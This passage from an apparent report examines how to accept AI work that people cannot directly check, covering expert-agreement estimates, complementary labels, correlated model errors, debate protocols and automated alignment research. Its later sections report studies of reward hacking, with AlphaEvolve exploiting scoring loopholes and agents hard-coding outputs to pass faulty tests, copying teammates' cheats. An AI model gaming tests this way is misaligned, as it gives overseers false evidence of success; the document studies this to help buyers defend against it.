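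For a less extreme case, suppose the panel is right on 90% of items, and the model is right on 97% of those. Where the panel is wrong, the model repeats its mistake 80% of the time and gets the right answer 10% of the time. The model then agrees with the panel on 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 95.3% of items, but is right on only 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 88.3%. The agreement rate, which was supposed to be a floor on accuracy, is seven points above it.

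Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on pictures of coloured shapes, for which a computer could supply the correct answers. When people misjudged which shape was most common, the stronger of two models got it right 89.5% of the time. But those models were trained on computer-generated pictures. Models that judge sentences are usually trained on human labels, and probably learn some of the labellers' mistakes.

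Even if the assumption holds, the panel's mistakes limit what the method can show about a very good model. A perfect model agrees with the panel only where the panel is right, so if the panel is right 90% of the time, the method can show only that the model is at least 90% accurate. The method can show that a model beats the average expert at a task experts do fairly well, but it is of little use when the experts are mostly guessing.

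### Specialists who can only say no

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be quite sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) estimates a system's accuracy from such answers, which it calls complementary labels.

Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the buyer picks one specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's answer is correct. If the specialist says yes, the buyer knows the correct answer. If the specialist says no, the buyer knows one wrong answer, picked at random from the K − 1 wrong ones.

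A system that answers correctly never picks an answer that a specialist has ruled out. A system that answers wrongly has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers, so the chance that it is the ruled-out one is 1/(K − 1). Each mistake that the specialists expose therefore stands for K − 1 mistakes on average. If q is the share of questions on which the system avoided the ruled-out answer, its estimated accuracy is

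A = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − q) = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are 300 questions, each with four possible answers and a complementary label that rules out one wrong answer. If the system picked the ruled-out answer 15 times, those 15 mistakes imply about 45 in total, so the system is right about 85% of the time.

The estimate is correct on average but less precise than one from ordinary labels. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the buyer needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) complementary labels, where K is the number of possible answers and A is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many with four possible answers and an accuracy of 85%, and 71 times as many with 16 possible answers and an accuracy of 20%.

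Yin and colleagues tried the method on exam questions, mostly with the small model GPT-5-nano. With enough complementary labels to match the precision of the ordinary ones, the estimates came within about four percentage points of the accuracy measured with all the known answers:

| Test | Estimate from complementary labels | Accuracy from all known answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 75.7% | 78.0% |
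| MedQA (medical licensing) | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 63.7% | 59.5% |

The method worked poorly when the system had to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. The system's accuracy was 19% when measured with ordinary labels. The estimate from complementary labels was 11%, with a margin of error larger than the estimate.

Yin and colleagues made the complementary labels in these tests from the known answers, without using real specialists, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies them. If specialists wrongly rule out the correct answer on 1% of questions, a perfect system will appear wrong on 3% of them when there are four options and on 15% when there are 16.

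The arrangement also needs a specialist for every answer. If there is one answer that nobody can rule out, a system could pick it every time and score 100%. But if every answer has a reliable specialist, the buyer could ask all of them and see who says yes. The method then saves money on a task that a team of people could do, but it doesn't make a superhuman task checkable. It could help where people can recognise some wrong answers but not the right one, provided the buyer can still draw the ruled-out answers at random.

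### When everyone makes the same mistake

Another way to do without an answer key is to give the same task to several AI systems and trust the answer they agree on. In the 1980s, some safety engineers proposed testing critical software in a similar way. They would have two teams each write a version of the program, run both versions on many inputs, and accept any output on which the two agreed.

The experiment on 27 versions of one program, mentioned earlier, tested the assumption behind this. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities work separately, each writing a version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. In the million tests that followed, six programs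 never failed and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but on some inputs eight programs failed together.

Most of the students had only a few months' work experience. Professionals might have made fewer mistakes, but not necessarily more varied ones. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guesses among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

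Majority voting among models can't correct a mistake that most of them make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the test questions. The majority was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model, which scored 90.5%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how much a panel of AI judges is worth. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two judges, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A panel of n judges then carries about as much information as

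n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain and colleagues made a panel of ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two different prompts. The correlation was 0.206, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar result in its title, for nine models from seven families.

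Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what gets through when one model checks another. If the two have error rates p₁ and p₂, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each choose between two answers, err 8% of the time and have an error correlation of 0.56, much like the leading models. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items. With this correlation, they would both be wrong on 4.8%, so the second judge would approve about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

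Adding weaker models makes a panel more varied but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and small open ones were almost unrelated. On one set of questions, a mixed panel of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On another set, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better.

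Consistency checks can reveal some shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues gave pairs of models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false one, their answers look the same as those of two models that are right. On three sets of harder claims, 8% to 37% of what both models accepted was false, and the contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%.

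More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, nobody can show more shared error than the contradictions reveal. If the true claim in a pair were false and the false one true, the models' answers would stay the same, but a correct agreement would become a shared mistake.

So the buyer needs at least a few trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to find out which mistakes the judges share, and Xu and colleagues recommend using one to test their assumptions. For a superhuman task, a buyer can sometimes make such a set by starting from the answer, for example by multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors, or by hiding a fault in a program and asking the system to find it. The buyer can also use forecasts whose outcomes will be known early. A system may do better on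 such items than on the real work, because a fault that a person thought of hiding is probably easier to find than one nobody has thought of. Poor results are therefore a strong reason to reject the work, while good results are weaker evidence for accepting it.

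## Can people accept open-ended work by ruling on criticisms of it?

A buyer who cannot judge a long piece of work may still be able to judge one criticism of it. Suppose an AI system writes a 60-page emergency power plan that a hospital's manager cannot follow. A second system points out that page 12 puts both backup generators in the basement, while page 31 says the basement floods. The manager can read those two pages and see that the criticism is right.

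Like the bug report described earlier, the two pages show an error. One error is enough to send the plan back, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the plan is sound.

### Answers that survive criticism

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases a definition of correctness on this idea. An answer is "critique-resilient" if a given set of critics has failed to produce a valid criticism of it within a fixed budget for checking. A judge can uphold a criticism, reject it or leave it unresolved. Whether an answer passes depends on the critics, the judge and the budget, so an answer that passes now can fail later against better critics.

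Critics can claim that the answer contains an error, that the question is ambiguous or contradictory, or that the answer leaves out something the judge needs to check it. The last claim is especially useful for superhuman work. It lets a buyer reject an answer because nobody can check it, without having to show that it is wrong, which gives the supplier a reason to make the work checkable.

Marro and colleagues used the definition to rank eight language models at mathematics without an answer key:

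1. A model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other seven models look for faults in both. A single upheld criticism removes the question.
3. Each of the seven answers the question. A model that gives up loses the round.
4. The author of the question accepts each answer or criticises it, and has to supply a witness with any criticism.
5. The author and the answerer argue over the criticism for up to five turns each. Either can concede.
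6. The six models not involved vote. A unanimous vote settles the matter, and otherwise people decide.
7. The author wins the round if the criticism stands, and the answerer wins if it doesn't. The round doesn't count if the judges can't decide or if the question turns out to be faulty.

Each model wrote one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics, for a total of 352 questions. Seven models attempted each question, producing 2,464 answers. The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. They spent about 90 hours on the work.

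A statistical model then turned the wins and losses into scores. If β is a model's strength and θ is the difficulty of a question, the chance that the model's answer survives is

1 / (1 + e^(θ − β))

The method estimates each question's difficulty along with the models' strengths, so nobody has to rate difficulty beforehand. The resulting scores put the eight models in much the same order as three benchmarks based on mathematics competitions, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.85. The ranking hardly changed when each model in turn replaced the human judges, with correlations of at least 0.98, even when the judge was GPT-3.5, the weakest of the eight at answering. This is encouraging evidence that a judge can rule on criticisms of work it could not have produced.

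### From ranking suppliers to accepting an answer

Ranking suppliers by how many of their answers survive criticism can give the right order even if critics miss many wrong answers, as long as they miss a similar share of each supplier's. Suppose one supplier is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and the critics miss 30% of each one's wrong answers. Then 86% of the first supplier's answers survive and 72% of the second's, which ranks them correctly, but 7% of the first supplier's surviving answers are wrong, and 17% of the second's. The order would be the same if the critics missed half of all wrong answers.

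Some wrong answers did get through in the experiment. Marro and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, compare 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question. It found that the answers in 160 pairs contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Of the pairs involving GPT-3.5, 14% to 18% were contradictory, compared with at most 0.4% among the strongest models. The strongest models may contradict each other less because they are rarely wrong, or because they make the same mistakes, as language models tend to do.

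To accept a single answer, the buyer needs to know how often the critics catch a real error. Let p be the chance that the answer was right before anyone criticised it, and d the chance that the critics expose an error if there is one. If the judges never uphold a false criticism, the chance that a surviving answer is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p at 80%, critics who catch 90% of errors raise it to about 98%, while critics who catch 44% raise it only to 88%. The 44% figure comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. A buyer can also estimate d by planting errors, though the estimate will probably be too high.

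A ranking can also leave out disputes that the judge can't resolve, but a buyer has to accept or reject the work. If unresolved criticisms count in the supplier's favour, the supplier gains by making the work hard to follow. If they count against it, a hostile critic can block any delivery by raising points too complicated to judge. Marro and colleagues treated making too many claims as grounds for rejecting a criticism, though no critic tried it. A contract could similarly limit how many criticisms each critic may submit, and it should specify what happens to any left unresolved.

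### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, as a way to supervise systems whose work people can't assess directly. Each debater attacks a weak point in the other's argument, and the disagreement narrows until it concerns something the judge can check.

Suppose a supplier reports the total of 1,048,576 invoices and a critic says it is wrong. The supplier has to give a separate total for each half of the pile. The judge checks that the two add up to the whole, and the critic says which half it disputes. They divide that half in the same way and keep going. After 20 divisions, the judge has checked 20 additions and has one invoice left to read. If the original total was wrong, at least one of the two smaller totals must be wrong at every stage, so a critic that knows the correct figures always wins. If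 the original total was right, the supplier can always win by giving correct figures.

Debate resembles the interactive proofs described earlier, and in theory it can also settle a very wide range of questions. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debates can settle exactly the questions in the class PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions with a moderate amount of memory, given unlimited time.

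The 2018 result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem that can arise without it, now known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a supplier defends a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument that contains one wrong step, which neither system can identify. The critic may detect that the conclusion is false, but it has to name the wrong step, and a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge can't just side with the critic, because a correct 1,000-step argument would look the same.

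Later protocols avoid this problem for some kinds of argument. One from 2024 works for debaters with limited computing power, but only on a narrower class of problems. One from 2025 covers arguments that still hold if a few of their parts are wrong, but it guarantees correct results only on average. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for those same arguments, with a guarantee for each question.

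Their example is a conclusion that counts as true if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the supplier claims that 66 of them meet this test. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so the supplier is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random then has a better than one in four chance of finding one that fails. But if the supplier had claimed only 50 papers, a single bad one would overturn the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new protocol, the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the supplier loses if the critic shows this.

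Debate saves more checking when each part of an argument rests on further parts. If there are three levels and each claim rests on 99 more, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. If the critic has at least a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each level, it reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least one of every 64 debates on average, so about 300 debates are enough to expose a false conclusion with 99% probability. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better unless it assumes something about how human judgements work.

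Their guarantee holds only if the judge is right about the small claim at the end. It also doesn't help with a long chain of deductions, which fails if any step is wrong. A proof assistant is better suited to checking such a chain, if the supplier can write it formally. For arguments that rest on many human judgements, a buyer could use a simple version of the rule and reject any argument that would fail if a single judgement were wrong.

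### Debate with real judges

Experiments have given mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. The judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The debates raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements did not significantly change accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

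*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a buyer who questions one AI system's answer is in the same position as the people who had a single adviser. Adding a critic therefore seems worthwhile, but "a judge sided with the supplier after a debate" would be a very weak acceptance criterion, because 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Groups of judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted votes.

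Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, stronger models solved programming and logic problems and criticised the solutions, with weaker models as judges. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

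Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer can test both conditions beforehand on problems with known answers. The buyer may not need a full debate, because further rounds of argument made no measurable difference and one independent criticism brought most of the benefit.

Critics can also win for the wrong reasons. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model judging who won. Without a critic, the judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones as training went on. Adding a critic kept the judge's performance up for much longer and raised the solver's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% from training on the true answers. But this worked only when the critic was limited to 150 words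 or fewer. In early runs without a limit, the criticisms grew longer until the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long ones.

People have similar weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that an argument's style can sway human judges whether or not the argument supports the right answer. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), even a debate that reaches the right verdict can influence how the judge interprets the evidence. A buyer should therefore treat a verdict as settling only the claim in dispute.

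### When AI assistance makes errors harder to catch

People who rule on AI work will often have AI assistance, which may make them worse at catching the system's mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was safe. Sampura Research led the study, with contributors from Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. The 416 participants worked separately, and the study used the most common answer among three people as the human answer.

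Without assistance, the human answers were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so a buyer who always knew which one to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks and filled in the answers it was confident about.

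| Human accuracy | With Sonnet's suggestions | With Gemini's smaller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The overall figure barely moved with Sonnet's suggestions because a loss and a gain nearly cancelled out. The figure fell by 16.1 points on the 34.7% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, which lowered the overall figure by 5.6 points. It rose by 7.3 points on the other 65.3%, which added 4.8. The loss matters more to a buyer who employs people to catch the system's errors. Even when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, people seldom chose the right one. They did so 11% and 16% of the time on two of the data sets.

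Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and don't claim that the assistance caused the differences. They also counted a model as wrong if it had answered the question wrongly on its own, though it may have told the participants something different. But the pattern appeared with both models and both kinds of assistance, so a buyer should take it seriously.

Other studies suggest confidence is a poor guide here. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. The experts in *EduPanel* often noticed an error in the AI system's rating but left their own rating unchanged. A buyer should therefore ask judges to rule on each alleged error separately, not just to give the work an overall score.

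Shi and colleagues suggest having people record their own judgement before they see the AI system's, or showing them evidence without the system's verdict, but their study tested neither. A buyer could try both on work with planted errors and keep only those that help people find more of the errors.

### Work with no page to point to

All of this works only if a critic can point to the errors in an answer. Marro and colleagues call a field witness-admitting if its wrong answers contain errors that somebody can verify from a short excerpt. They consider mathematics a good example and doubt that their method applies to policy analysis or ethics.

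A company might have to judge a five-year plan for leaving a declining market. If the plan misstates last year's sales, a critic can show the judge the accounts. But the plan may be bad because it gives too much weight to something true, such as a rival's debts. The critic then has no single piece of evidence that shows the mistake, so a bad plan can survive every criticism unless the judge weighs the whole plan, which the criticisms were supposed to make unnecessary.

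### Accepting automated alignment research

The most consequential dispute over such work concerns alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI companies want AI systems to do more of this research, partly because human researchers may be too slow to keep up with AI development. Someone must then decide whether to accept the results.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that this could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Their co-author Geoffrey Irving helped to invent debate. They are concerned with the final safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a hidden goal. Producing this estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have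 no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

One such task is deciding what an experiment shows. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so they run substitutes, such as tests of honesty. They then have to judge how much these tests reveal about what the model would do in the real situation.

Combining evidence is another example. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming in a model that people initially gave a 50% chance of scheming. A scheming model would pass each study half the time. If the studies are independent, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming model would pass every study if the assumption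 were false. The probability that the model is scheming is then about 9%. Each study may be free of errors, so a critic who checked them one by one would find no witness.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In one of their examples, an agent tests a model for scheming with a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The systems will also produce far more research than people can review, and some of it may be based on arguments that people can't follow.

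The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, especially about alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check. His goal is an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts and could then help with the rest. He doesn't ask whether people could evaluate a superintelligence's work.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first has a number to improve, such as a model's error rate. The second is like ordinary science, in which people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with new experiments. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. He considers people's record at judging conceptual research fairly weak, because experts still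 disagree so much.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first. The resulting systems could run a huge number of experiments on evaluation methods, including debate and tools for examining a model's internal workings. People could then use the best methods to judge conceptual research. They could also examine the system that produced it, for example by testing whether it stays honest when it moves from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. Carlsmith notes that people already rely on this kind of evidence with human colleagues, whom they trust partly because they know those colleagues are trying to do good work.

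Both sides think the plan could fail without any scheming and doubt that debate can handle every hard judgement. But Carlsmith thinks much experimental alignment research is about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even apparently clear-cut tasks involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to test for, and that the experiments measure only a substitute for what matters.

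They also disagree about how much conceptual work has to come first. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case for the first automated researchers would be partly conceptual, but he is cautiously optimistic that it won't need major advances that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think that putting the evidence together is one of the steps most likely to introduce an undetected error, even if people do it, and they don't expect later research to correct the error in time. Physicists gave up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, after experiments went against it, and nobody was harmed in the meantime. But a company that relied on a mistaken safety assessment could release a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake.

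Recent results support the first half of Carlsmith's plan. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. Their methods beat ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But the agents were working to improve scores, which is the easiest kind of research to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues could accept all these results and still doubt that anyone can say what the results imply about a much more capable model.

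The essay *Alignment is not solved* suggests ways to make up for poor judgement in AI researchers, such as letting them try many ideas and replicating the most interesting results many times. Replication would expose results that were due to luck, but not a false assumption that all the replications shared, as in the example of the ten studies.

Bowkis and colleagues have the stronger argument about the final assessment, because Carlsmith's plan also depends on somebody judging correctly how far the evidence extends. His distinction is still useful for deciding what to accept. A conceptual result can become testable if it makes predictions, as Einstein's theory of relativity did. A buyer could therefore require each conceptual report to include predictions and the observations that would disprove them, and accept the parts that pass those tests. The other parts may be worth reading, but the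 buyer should not rely on them for an irreversible decision.

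## What happens when the system can aim at the test instead of the task?

A test can be a fair sign of quality until a supplier uses it to pick the highest scorer from many attempts. Suppose an AI system writes railway timetables, and the buyer's scoring program has a flaw. One timetable in 100 is good. One in 100,000 is bad but triggers the flaw and scores higher than any good one can. If the supplier delivers the first timetable that passes, the chance that it is bad is about 1 in 1,000. But suppose the supplier generates a million timetables and delivers the one with the highest score. About ten of them will trigger the flaw, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 22,000, so the buyer will almost certainly get a bad timetable.

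The scoring program is the same in both cases, but the second supplier searched harder. Training a model to raise a score can have the same effect, because training reinforces whatever earned the points. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a passing score. A buyer who knows railways might notice two trains on the same track, but a buyer of superhuman work may have little besides the score to judge it by.

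### A score better than the best possible

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve runs a collection of programs, scores each one and has a language model write variations on the best. People usually supply the scoring program, and AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in it instead of solving the problem.

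In one problem, the goal is to find the fewest triangles a network can contain, where a triangle is three points that are all linked to each other. This minimum depends on how many links the network has, and mathematicians already know the curve that gives it. AlphaEvolve had to find 100 networks as close to the curve as possible. The scoring program plotted the networks, joined their positions with straight lines, and gave higher scores for a smaller area underneath. In places those lines could run below the true curve, so AlphaEvolve soon found an answer with a smaller area than the true minimum.

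AlphaEvolve could hardly have cheated deliberately, because Georgiev and colleagues had purposely not told it what the problem was, only that it had to find 100 lists of numbers. They noticed the mistake because they knew the best possible score. A buyer of superhuman work usually won't know that score, but can use a proved limit to catch the same kind of mistake. For example, if no loading plan can use fewer than ten containers and a plan is scored as using nine, the scoring program is wrong.

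To fix the problem, Georgiev and colleagues replaced the straight lines with lines that can never run below the true curve. The new score could make an answer look worse than it was, but never better. If a score s never exceeds the true quality q, then

s ≥ pass mark implies q ≥ pass mark

however the supplier raised s. They used the same idea to look for the largest sofa that fits through a corridor with two turns, counting only the parts that provably stayed inside the corridor all the way. In a corridor one unit wide, AlphaEvolve's sofa has a volume of at least 1.81, compared with an estimated 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. The drawback of such a cautious score is that it will reject some good work.

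Using an AI model as part of the test adds another weak point. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden formula by querying a cheap language model that had been given the formula. The highest-scoring programs got the model to reveal it.

### Passing without breaking a rule

A scoring program can be correct and still test too little. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that could tile a square grid of any size with as few rectangles as possible, leaving one square uncovered in each row and column. They tested the programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those, but its program was unreliable on other sizes. Only 100 of the first 10,000 whole numbers are perfect squares, so the test covered very few of the sizes they had asked for.

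Nobody cheated in that case, just as the Wrights didn't cheat by choosing a light passenger for their speed trial. Both tests left something unspecified.

The same thing happens with software. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge into an open-source program, reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. They would have rejected about half, even after an adjustment for the roughly one third of previously accepted human fixes that they also rejected. The tests had not covered everything the maintainers cared about. Some of the AI fixes were badly written, some broke other parts of the program, and others did not solve the problem. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so newer ones may do better.

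OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) says the company abandoned the benchmark, which it had released itself, because some of the tests were flawed and benchmark material had leaked into the training of newer models.

Cognition, which makes a coding agent, worked with more than 20 maintainers on a stricter benchmark, FrontierCode. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, a solution passes only if it meets every "blocker", a criterion that a maintainer would insist on before merging it. Failing even one blocker gives a solution a score of zero, however good the rest is, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

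That is safer than an average, which lets a supplier offset a serious fault with high marks elsewhere. If security counts for 10% of a score, completely insecure code can still get 90%. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the system may concentrate on one part of a score and neglect the others, or ignore a penalty if that raises the total.

Even a maintainer's approval is only a proxy for success at the task. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine brought no significant gain or made matters worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. A buyer should first run any test of an improvement on the old version to check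 that the test fails there.

A gap between test results and finished work can arise even when the tests are good. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best two agents in a simulated software company passed about 63% of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. If each assignment has six independent parts, an agent that gets each part right 63% of the time will complete only about 6% of its assignments, even if it never games the tests.

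### When agents break the rule

Deliberate cheating is different because the system has been told not to do it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that every correct solution failed it. The agents were told not to change the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted a general formula that happened to fit the tests as honest, but not code that singled out the test inputs. A contract could make the same distinction.

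If a system exploits a loose order, the buyer should correct the order. If the system breaks a stated rule, the buyer also has reason to doubt its other work.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Agents working in teams could see the code their teammates had submitted, usually with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. The results below all come from that model but from several different experiments:

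| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

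The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated. One likely reason is that the record still contained code that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could do. Removing rejected cheats from the record might help, but Vaid has not tested that.

In networks of 256 agents, where no work was labelled, one planted cheater was enough for cheating to spread. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

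Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A buyer or supplier can therefore limit this carryover by starting each job with new agents and an empty record.

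These results may not apply to all AI work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so a model's brand isn't a reliable guide for buyers.

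An honest agent could not pass the faulty test. Buyers of superhuman work may set such tests by accident. Telling agents that the test was known to be faulty reduced copying in all three models Vaid tried, from 86% to 44% in one of them. A buyer should disclose known flaws, and a contract should pay a supplier for showing that a criterion is wrong or impossible, because otherwise an honest supplier loses its fee.

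### Published criteria and withheld tests

A supplier needs to know the criteria to set a price or decide whether to bid. Publishing the criteria also makes it harder for a buyer to change them after delivery, as Harrison thought Parliament had done with the longitude prize. The US Army told bidders exactly how it would time their flying machines, and this did little harm because the easiest way to do well on the speed course was to build a fast machine.

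Even a short account of how acceptance works may tempt AI agents to cheat. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. Of 68 agents who saw an empty record and were not told this, four cheated.

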